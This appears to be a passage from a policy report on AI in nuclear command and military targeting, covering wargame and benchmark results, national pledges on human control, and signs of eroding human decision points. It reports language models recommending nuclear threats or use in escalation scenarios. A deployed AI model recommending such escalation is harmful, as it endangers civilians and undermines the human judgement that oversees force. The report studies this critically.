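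In the escalation scenarios, the model recommended one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The last two columns show how often the five answers to the same prompt agreed and how often they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

| Model | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | All five answers agree | Nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
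|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |

Averaged over the models, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31 percent when the models advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of the difference between countries may reflect real policy. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a follow-up check, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

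The researchers did not test deadlines. The closest they came was to add two sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike. These raised the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The effect on the other five models was too small to distinguish from chance.

GPT-5.2, tested in both studies, almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark but reached 450 or more in every one of Payne's deadline games. The benchmark asks for a single choice with nothing to win, while in Payne's games the model had been losing territory for many turns and faced a known deadline. A government could not predict from either result alone what the model might recommend in a real crisis.

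### Role play, prompts and human players

The models were playing roles that researchers had written. One of Payne's leaders was "unpredictable, cunning, dramatic", so a model that played him boldly was following instructions. Payne replies that three models given the same profiles behaved very differently, and that each kept its style whichever side it played. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show how much less any of them would have escalated with calmer leaders and different rules.

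The benchmark's answer options also influenced the results. The options were one restrained choice and four escalatory ones, and a model choosing at random would pick a nuclear option 40 percent of the time. Every model's rate was well below that. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options, the models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Most of the alternatives the models proposed across the whole check resembled a listed option with conditions attached.

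Human players also escalate in wargames, where nobody dies. Payne suggests that models may treat nuclear use lightly because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, but wargame players don't feel much of that fear either. He also concedes that luck may partly explain 80 years without nuclear war. The fair comparison is between models and human experts answering the same questions, as Lamparth and colleagues did in 2024. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues did this, so they can compare models with one another but cannot show that people would have been more careful.

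### Advice to a leader and authority to launch

The experiments are most useful for judging AI as an adviser. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one out of five answers to a particular question. A staff officer who asks once, as someone in a hurry is likely to do, has a 20 percent chance of bringing that recommendation to the president. An officer who asks five times and accepts only advice that appears at least three times has a 6 percent chance. If the model recommends the threat half the time, asking again doesn't lower the chance, though the officer would at least see from the conflicting answers that the advice was unreliable.

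Even so, these studies did not test how people use the models' advice. Kahn and colleagues tested people with an algorithm that identified targets, and Jensen and colleagues tested models with no human user. A closer test would give serving officers a few minutes to judge a warning with an AI adviser that was sometimes wrong, and compare them with officers given more time. Military systems also have their own instructions and documents, so they may behave differently from the models in the benchmark.

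The studies provide much less evidence about launch authority. Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Even Lowther and McGiffin, who proposed the American "dead hand", preferred a narrow system that matched an attack to a planned response. Such a system would mainly have to recognise a real attack, and neither Payne's games nor the benchmark tested that.

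Nor would a perfect score show that a model was safe. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, one can be 95 percent confident only that its true error rate is below:

Highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in 29,580 escalation responses, which came from only 76 scenarios, each repeated with small changes. If every such recommendation would have been an error and each scenario counts as one independent trial, the upper limit on its error rate is about 4 percent. If all 29,580 responses were independent, the limit would be about 1 in 10,000.

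The human record is no stronger by this measure. People correctly rejected all four serious false alarms between 1979 and 1995, but four successes in four trials are compatible with a failure rate of about 50 percent.

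## 2022–2026: what governments have promised about human control

A person can usefully check a machine only with enough time and some independent information, and governments have promised less than that. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, but lists none from Israel or North Korea. The seven governments worded their statements differently, and the wording determines which steps between the sensor and the missile they have agreed to leave to people.

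### "Informing and executing"

In January 2021 an official American commission on AI recommended that the main nuclear powers declare that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Britain made a similar promise in June 2022. Whatever use it made of AI, it would keep "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times. (A submarine captain whose letter of last resort left the choice to him would be exercising human control, but hardly political control.)

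In August 2022 Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. That October the Biden administration promised in its Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of American nuclear policy, to keep a human "in the loop" for the same kinds of action, in decisions to end nuclear use as well as to start it.

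This is the broadest of the national promises because it covers "informing" the decision as well as executing it. In Blair's timetable, the warning crew's report and the call to the president inform the decision, and the war room's code check and the launch crew's authentication execute it. The promise therefore covers all five steps in the timetable, including the president's decision.

The promises are less clear about what the person at each step must be able to do. Neither text defines which actions are "critical". Software already identifies a launch from satellite data before an operator validates it, so a human can be "involved" just by confirming what the software found. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" describes weapons that need an operator to select and authorise targets, and a warning officer does neither. The fictional sergeant in Falcone and colleagues' article,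 who has under two minutes and can't see the raw data, would arguably satisfy both promises.

### The decision and the order

On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the statement in their summaries of the meeting, but they signed no agreement. The statement covers only one of Blair's five steps, so a machine could assess the warning, recommend a response and transmit the order without breaching it.

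The following month, in section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. "Positive" presumably means that someone has to act before a launch can proceed, which would rule out a system that fires unless a person cancels it. This is stricter than requiring human "involvement". But execution begins after the president has decided, so on a narrow reading the phrase covers the war room and the launch crews but not the people who assess warnings of an attack.

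Lowther and McGiffin proposed a "dead hand", in which a machine would carry out responses that the president had chosen in advance. Whether a promise of human control rules this out depends on how the promise is worded.

- Under the Biden–Xi statement, supporters could argue that a human had made the decision, perhaps years earlier.
- Under Section 1638, the scheme would fail if the machine launched the missiles itself, but it might pass if crews still turned the keys on the machine's order.
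- The 2022 wording clearly excludes it, because no person would judge whether the attack was real.

### Russian and Chinese wording

In comments to the United Nations on military AI in December 2024, Russia called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint" and said the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force. But it opposed putting "meaningful human control" and terms such as "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them.

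Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found that each country has its own understanding of "human control". One may mean a human in the loop and another a human on the loop. Countries also define nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) differently. In China, the term refers mainly to software and applications for technical systems, whereas the American term also covers warning, planning and the direction of forces. Two governments could therefore both promise human control over NC3 and have different equipment in mind.

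Undefined terms are also a reason to negotiate definitions, but Russia has not proposed a more precise term. Pakistan, by contrast, supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it.

China's white paper of November 2025 says it is essential that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that relevant weapons systems remain under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". A person can be responsible for something they did not choose, as a captain is for a crew's mistake. The stated purpose of human control is also narrow, because a launch ordered by China's leaders on a false warning would be authorised. The wording therefore does little about the main danger of the early-warning counterstrike that the Pentagon believes China is developing.

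### Resolution 80/23

In the broadest text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025, resolution 80/23), the UN General Assembly "demands" human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". In the preamble, the Assembly expresses concern that AI could lead to "shortened action and response windows", but it does not ask for more time in the operative paragraphs.

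The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the countries that voted against it were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

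Several of these governments had already promised much of what the resolution asks. Its preamble quotes the Biden–Xi statement and attributes the phrase "informing and executing" to France and Britain, without mentioning that the United States also signed the paper containing that phrase. France, Britain and the United States voted against the resolution.

Bjertén and Varella (2025) wrote in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, an editorial after the committee vote, that the nuclear states' votes signalled "grave danger". That reads a lot into the votes. The American delegation objected to a companion resolution on military AI because it risked "creating a global governance regime", and may have seen the nuclear resolution the same way. Mexico, which drafted the nuclear resolution, had tried to address such worries. Its delegate said that the draft proposed no new mechanism or process,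 according to an automatic transcript (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025).

But the resolution calls for "common understandings" and confidence-building measures, and it put the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda. A government that wanted no outside scrutiny of its nuclear command could see that as a first step toward it. Some governments may also have disliked the preamble, which calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. The votes are better evidence that nuclear states want to define human control for themselves than that they plan to give it up.

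### The promises of 2026

In a February 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the Indian foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". On 19 October an Indian member of parliament, Manish Tewari, told a UN committee that India supported the principle that the decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The February statement was a commitment about nuclear weapons decisions in general, while the October one was a principle about the decision to use them, though the difference may only reflect different speechwriters. Tewari also acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions".

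The United States and Russia both addressed human control in their national reports to the 2026 NPT review conference. The Trump administration promised, without exception, to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" any presidential decision to start or end nuclear use. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation of the 2022 policy, which was probably the intention. But the 2022 policy required a human for "all actions critical to" informing and executing those decisions, and the new promise omits that phrase. Read literally, one person somewhere in the warning process might now be enough to satisfy it.

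In its report, Russia assigned human involvement and judgment "a decisive role" in nuclear matters, with strict oversight by the country's top military and political leaders. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) also quotes Russia as calling this approach "an immutable constant". The Perimeter system could fit the description, since leaders have to switch it on and officers in the bunker decide whether to launch. But it is meant for use when those leaders are dead, and the report doesn't explain how strict oversight would work then.

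The conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row, so these remained separate national promises. The leaders of China, Russia and the United States had a chance to combine them when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the published text, has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear risk. The last reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

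The declaration contains nothing about AI, human control, warning systems or decision time, and it sets no date for the dialogue. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that Putin said afterwards nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions. The declaration neither repeats nor withdraws what Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024.

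### Who could change the promises

The table sets out the wording and legal force of the main texts. "Execution" means the steps after a leader's decision.

| Text | Steps it clearly covers | Form | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Warning, advice, decision, execution | Joint statement | Each government for itself |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Warning, advice, decision, execution | Executive policy | The president |
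| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Decision | Two summaries of a meeting | Either government |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Execution | Statement of policy in a law | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Control of weapons systems | Government policy paper | China's leaders |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | The whole command system | Recommendation to states | The General Assembly, but it does not bind states |
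| Indian statement, February 2026 | Decisions | Speech | The Indian government |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Warning, advice, decision, execution, perhaps with fewer people | National report | The president |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Unclear beyond a "decisive role" for people | National report | Russia's leaders |

None of these promises is a treaty, and only Section 1638 is law. It is a weak law because Congress wrote "should not" rather than "shall not", and courts can normally enforce little in a statement of policy. In practice, the president and the Pentagon decide what counts as a positive human action. The law does make a public reversal harder, because a president would need Congress to change the written policy.

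Governments can drop promises that are not legally binding without announcing it. In 2023 the State Department drafted a declaration on responsible military AI for other governments to join. The draft included the 2022 wording about "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but Kimball points out that the current version does not. The American policy itself survived the change from Biden to Trump, though with altered wording.

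A change of president is the only real pressure these promises are publicly known to have faced. No reported nuclear alarm has involved a warning that modern AI helped to produce. The promises have also been easy to keep, because much of the American command system was too old to run current AI when the Federation of American Scientists held its workshop. Strategic Command's head told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission, which he described as analysing large streams of data. The promises would face a harder test in a crisis where new equipment gave a president warnings faster than people could check them and the opponent had similar equipment.

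### Whether loose promises help

Because the wording was loose, Biden and Xi could endorse a sentence on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons without settling what counts as control or opening their command systems to inspection. The United Nations then quoted that sentence and urged other states to make similar declarations. Officers and legislators can also cite a public promise against a proposal to automate a launch, and American commanders have repeated this one when describing their plans for AI.

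Governments have practical reasons not to make these promises too exact. A detailed list of who must approve each decision would help an attacker choose whom to cut off first. A strict rule might also block useful software, such as programs that test sensors for faults.

Kimball calls the principle of a human in the loop necessary but "clearly insufficient" and considers national policies, which can change, inadequate. Flawed outputs, tampering with data and automation bias can mislead the person in the loop. The Arms Control Association adds that, as of July 2026, the major nuclear powers had no agreed definitions and were not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice.

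The promises also cover only a state's own decisions. A government can keep a person in charge of its launches while using AI to find another country's missile trucks and submarines. Kimball warns, as do Su and colleagues, that such tracking could undermine a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. Su and colleagues add that the state might respond by adopting launch on warning. Its leaders would then have fewer minutes to decide, even though no government had broken its promise.

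The largest omission from the pledges is decision time. A president with two minutes to decide is in control by every definition in the table. A minimum decision time would be hard to promise because the government would have to give up any plan that depends on launching silo missiles before they are hit. Obama's 2013 instruction to reduce the role of launch under attack addressed short decision times more directly than any of the pledges, though he kept the capability.

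The promises therefore seem well justified where they are most specific, on the final choice, because they make it politically harder to hand that choice to a machine. They are misleading when officials cite them in answer to questions about warning software or short deadlines, which most of the texts barely address.

Kimball's alternatives go further:

- physically disconnecting AI used for early warning from the authority to launch
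- barring AI-assisted software from choosing nuclear targets
- moving away from plans for prompt retaliation
- reporting regularly to a standing group of government experts on the use of AI in nuclear command

A state's own engineers could check the physical separation, but a rival could not easily do so, and a ban on target-selection software would be even harder to verify. Reporting would be easier to start, although governments would choose what to disclose.

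Nuclear states have shown little interest in binding rules on any kind of military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes a three-day exchange in Geneva in June as the first such meeting under UN auspices, and Kimball found it inconclusive. At the November talks on autonomous weapons, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the regulation that about 100 countries wanted, according to *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (Africanews, 2026).

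Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear states start more modestly, by telling one another which features of AI systems they find destabilising and then working out which nuclear functions need human oversight. The three governments could discuss those questions in the dialogue promised in Shenzhen if they agree to hold it and put AI on the agenda.

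## Signs that human decision points are being lost

A government could keep all its pledges about human control while its officers lost the time or information they need to change an outcome. This would probably happen through autonomy creep, the transfer of decisions to machines in small steps. Each step usually has a sensible reason, and nobody presents it as ending human control. The evidence is scattered through documents that governments produce for other purposes, such as manuals, tenders, training courses and audits.

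The table lists 13 signs in five groups. The last column names a case in which the sign appeared before people lost a decision point or made a serious mistake. "None" means the sign appeared in none of the alarms, shootdowns and wars described earlier.

| Group | Sign | Where an outsider could see it | Innocent explanation | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | New definition of the person's role | Old and new texts of directives and manuals | The text is catching up with existing equipment | None |
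| Doctrine | Wider exceptions to the normal rules | Lists of exempt weapons and permitted modes | Enemy weapons have become faster | Patriot, 1991 |
| Doctrine | Easier waivers | Rules on who can sign one, and why | The old procedure was too slow in an emergency | None |
| Procurement | Required response time shorter than a person needs | Tenders, budget requests, test reports | The weapon fires only at missiles | Phalanx, 1980 |
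| Procurement | Default changes from approval to veto | Operating manuals, makers' brochures | The setting is for emergencies | Patriot, 1991 |
| Staffing and training | More systems or targets per operator | Staffing tables, exercise reports | Software does the clerical work | Targeting exercises, 2023–24 (weak) |
| Staffing and training | Less practice in manual operation | Course outlines, military research papers | Simulators have replaced live practice | Patriot, 1991–2003 |
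| Exercises | Fewer minutes to decide | Published scenarios, retired officers' accounts | Organisers are testing the worst case | American nuclear exercises (weak) |
| Exercises | Operators rarely overrule the machine | Test reports, audits | The machine is usually right | None |
| Oversight | Deadlines for safety and legal approval | Memoranda, press releases | Requests were stuck in a queue | None |
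| Oversight | Smaller review offices | Audits, budget requests | Another office does the work | None |
| Oversight | Safeguards refused or ignored | Audits, accident reports | The money did more good elsewhere | NORAD before 1979, Patriot in 1992, missile silos after 1998 |
| Oversight | Suppliers' limits removed from contracts | Lawsuits, company statements | Officials, not companies, should set policy | None |

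### What the earlier cases support

Patriot provides the best evidence, because several signs appeared together years before the 2003 shootdowns. The Army dropped its rule against automatic mode in 1991, cut crew training and ignored Hawley's warning. An observer who followed the Army's manuals and training schedules in the 1990s could have noticed that crews were losing the ability to question the machine.

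The signs listed here can show that people are losing a decision, but observers still have to assess how much harm a mistake would do. The Phalanx gun starts hitting missiles 1.5 km from the ship, which leaves nobody time to approve a shot. It was therefore predictable from the specification that the gun would fire automatically, but its known errors have been small.

Of these signs, refused or ignored safeguards are supported by the most cases. NORAD had not received its separate test computer before the 1979 false alarm, and the Air Force had not carried out some of the 1998 recommendations before the 2010 missile outage. Outsiders mostly learned of these refusals after the accidents, but they can catch some earlier by checking whether a department has carried out its auditors' recommendations.

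The evidence is weak in two of the cases. A small targeting cell matched a much larger one in the 2023 and 2024 exercises, but nobody outside the military knows how carefully officers later reviewed targets in Iran. Retired officers said that nuclear exercises rushed the president, but no president has yet faced the real decision.

Six of the signs have no known cases, though for some this may be only because nobody kept records. These six are reasons to ask whether someone has lost a decision, but on their own they don't show that anyone has.

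All of these cases were also found by looking back from a known failure. Nobody has counted how often an army cut training or widened an exemption and nothing went wrong, so a single sign is weak evidence. Several signs in the same programme within a few years, as with Patriot, are much stronger evidence.

### How often operators overrule the machine

A low rate of overruling could mean that the machine is accurate or that people have stopped checking it. An observer who also knows how often the machine is wrong can tell these apart:

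Share of errors caught ≤ rate of overruling ÷ machine's error rate

Dividing the rate at which officers overrule the machine by its error rate gives an upper limit on the share of errors they catch, because they sometimes overrule it when it is right. Suppose officers overrule one recommendation in 1,000. If 10 percent of the recommendations are wrong, the rate reported for the Lavender system in Gaza, the officers catch at most 1 percent of the errors. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, perfect reviewers would overrule at the same rate.

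Organisers of an exercise can measure how often a crew catches errors by planting some. If the crew misses all of 20 planted errors, the organisers can be 95 percent confident that it would catch fewer than about 14 percent of similar errors. Repeating the test with three minutes per decision and then thirty would show how much the shorter time reduces detection. Armed forces rarely publish such figures, so outsiders would usually need an auditor or a legislator to obtain them.

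### Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and 2023

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without specifying how much is appropriate. Neither version requires a human in the loop, though many people believe the directive does.

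| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Selects and engages targets without further intervention by a "human operator" | The same, but by an "operator", defined as a person |
| Limits on an attack | Must finish within the intended time, or stop or ask for instructions | Must finish within the intended time and area, or stop or ask for instructions |
| Senior review | Three officials, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, before development and before fielding | Three officials, including the vice-chairman, before development and before fielding |
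| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from that review | Those protecting staffed bases and crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks | The same, plus those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Waiver | Deputy secretary of defence, for urgent military need | The same |
| AI | No separate rules | Must follow the Pentagon's AI principles |

The new text defines an operator as a person, so dropping the word "human" changed nothing, though it looks alarming. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions and notes that people still cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

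The wider exemption is a small sign that human decision points are being lost. The 2012 exemption let automatic guns protect the people on a ship or a base. The 2023 text extends it to defending a robot boat with nobody aboard. The case for automatic fire is weaker there, because failing to fire loses only a machine, while firing by mistake can still kill someone. One possible reason for the extension is that a boat far from its operators may have no other way to survive an attack by many drones at once. The 2023 text also added the limit on area and the AI principles, so on balance it left the role of human judgment about the same.

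### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and required it to review the new text every year. No press report up to early December announced an update, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force, unless the Pentagon replaced it without publicity.

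The wording of Trump's order to revise the directive is a reason to read the next version closely, though the order is not in itself a sign that decision points are being lost. He asked for AI that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities". A commander who switches on a weapon that then picks its own targets could meet that standard. The memorandum also defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which describes a human on the loop. It mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it. However, it does require rigorous testing and hold commanders accountable for obeying privacy and civil-liberties rules.

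According to a law firm's analysis published on Mondaq, the update could radically change the American approach. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, questioning whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He feared that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into killing allied soldiers or civilians, leading the host country to expel American forces. In the 1950s, Dulles similarly worried about what allies would do if they learned of Eisenhower's predelegation.

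When a new text appears, an observer could compare it with the 2023 version on these points:

- whether "appropriate levels of human judgment" survives, or a phrase about the chain of command replaces it
- whether "operator" still means a person
- which weapons become exempt from senior review, especially any that attack rather than defend, or that target people
- who can waive the review, and for what reasons
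- whether a weapon must still stop or ask for instructions when it can't finish an attack within the intended time and area

The order also affected nuclear policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* notes that Trump revoked certain Biden administration restrictions. He rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance, which included a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop for "informing and executing" presidential decisions on nuclear use. That prohibition appears to have been rescinded too. This may be only because Trump replaced the whole package, and a new policy on governing such AI was due within 90 days. The American pledge to the 2026 NPT conference and Section 1638 still stand, but an observer should check whether the new policy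 contains the same prohibition.

### A new chapter on targeting

The clearest sign of 2026 is in the Pentagon's revised doctrine for choosing targets, which it approved in April but did not release. Bloomberg obtained the document and described it in June. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a reprint of Bloomberg's report, quotes a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter describes current systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions" and envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

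The chapter anticipates a change in the default from human approval to human veto. It does not authorise any weapon, since it is about the future and Directive 3000.09 still applies. The same doctrine warns against relying on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, so the statement does not contradict the chapter's expectations for the future.

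Some targeting specialists hope that more software would prevent errors, for example by comparing a target with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to check. Such a check might have flagged the school in Minab. Because it would add information to a human decision, it would weigh against the other signs that human decision points are being lost.

### The counter-drone memorandum

Unauthorised drones have increasingly flown over American bases, some apparently in coordinated groups, and approval for equipment to stop them has often taken months. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up these approvals. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, who said the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving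 threat".

The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints the Pentagon's announcement, and ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds details. Under the memorandum:

- Lawyers should generally finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
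- If an official has not acted on a request within 30 days, the person who made it notifies Hegseth's office.
- The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Officials must issue interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk.
- Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force.

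According to the announcement, the memorandum leaves unchanged the rules on when a crew may act against a drone, so nobody in the firing chain loses a decision. Most of the memorandum is therefore evidence only of faster buying, including its plans for a single process to approve tested systems and for software to assign radio frequencies. Hegseth also specified that delivering equipment does not count as success unless operators have the training and permission to use it lawfully and safely. Unlike the signs in the table, that requirement is evidence against a loss of human decision points.

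The deadlines are a sign of weakening oversight, though no earlier case supports this. They put pressure on the lawyers and safety officials who check whether a crew can control the weapon. This matters more for counter-drone weapons than for most others, because Directive 3000.09 does not require senior review for supervised automatic weapons that protect staffed bases from massed attacks. The legal and safety reviews are therefore among the few checks left before crews receive those weapons.

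A refusal also requires a signed explanation, while the published summaries mention no such requirement for an approval. In November Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance that told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The original had given a deputy general counsel a role in legal support and in reviews before fielding. The corrected copy removed that role and sent completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser. This change may only correct a mistake about who does what, and Pentagon spokespeople did not immediately explain it. But the task force exists to get counter-drone equipment into use, so its adviser is not obviously independent.

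Much depends on what counts as a material change. A software update could let a system fire unless somebody vetoed it, without changing the hardware or the site. Neither published summary makes clear whether such an update would need a new safety review. That is probably the most important question to ask the Pentagon about the memorandum.

### Project Agincourt and the Autonomous Warfare Command

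On 30 September Hegseth announced a plan to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters led by a four-star officer. Project Agincourt is the one-year effort to set it up. A memo of 30 November sets target dates of 7 January 2027 for the Pentagon to send the president its choice of commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

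For now the command is a proposal. The National Law Review says the president can create it under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander. It adds that the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. If Congress doesn't pass it, the project's leaders wrote, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Those authorities appear to concern money and organisation, and nothing published gives the command power to change who approves an attack.

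Project Agincourt therefore mostly shows faster buying, but three details deserve attention:

- **How the project chooses weapons.** Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the military buys in large numbers, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. If the judges count only speed and hits, a drone that waits for a person's approval will lose to one that doesn't. MeriTalk's account mentions no score for human control.
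- **Who tests them.** A Senate bill for a similar command would give it its own authority to conduct operational tests. DOT&E, the testing office that examined Patriot's ability to identify aircraft, is independent of the services that buy the weapons. A command that tests its own purchases has more reason to pass them. The provision is only in the Senate's version, and it might still leave DOT&E with the last word.
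- **What "autonomous" means.** The Army has ordered faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by the 2028 fiscal year. This could mean guns that drive and reload themselves while a crew picks the targets, or guns that pick their own.

The Pentagon's plan to create career fields for robotics specialists could help preserve human decisions, because people who work with robotic systems for years should be better at spotting faults than crews who rotate through. In a few years, an observer could check whether the specialists' courses include manual operation.

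### The office that reviews AI projects

The best evidence on the size of a review office comes from GAO, Congress's auditor. GAO reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps teach staff the department's AI guidelines, had filled only three of the ten posts approved in 2023. The Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The published figures do not show whether the division was ever larger, so it may have stayed small rather than shrunk.

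GAO also questioned officials on ten of more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in service. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The guidelines are in a memo that officials are expected to follow, but it lacks the force of a formal instruction. GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the understaffing, and whether it does so will test the best-supported sign in the table.

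### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's model Claude is part of the Maven targeting system. The company wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the contract allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump then tried to end all federal use of Claude, and Hegseth moved to classify Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect security systems from foreign sabotage. Anthropic sued, as the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts.

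Trump's June memorandum bars companies from disabling models the military has deployed, Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*.

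Stopping a company from switching off a model is easier to justify than stopping it from setting limits on use, because soldiers can't safely depend on software that a supplier could disable during a battle. The government opposes such limits, arguing that elected officials, acting within the law, should decide which weapons the country uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. A supplier may know more than its customer about how a model fails, but it also has its reputation to protect.

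Removing a supplier's limit eliminates a check that the Pentagon could not change by itself. It does not take anyone out of the chain, because Directive 3000.09 applies regardless of the contract, but the Pentagon can rewrite that directive. The dispute therefore counts as an oversight sign, though again there is no earlier case to compare it with. It shows that Hegseth wanted to keep the option of such weapons, but not that he planned to use Claude in one.

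### Applying the list to China

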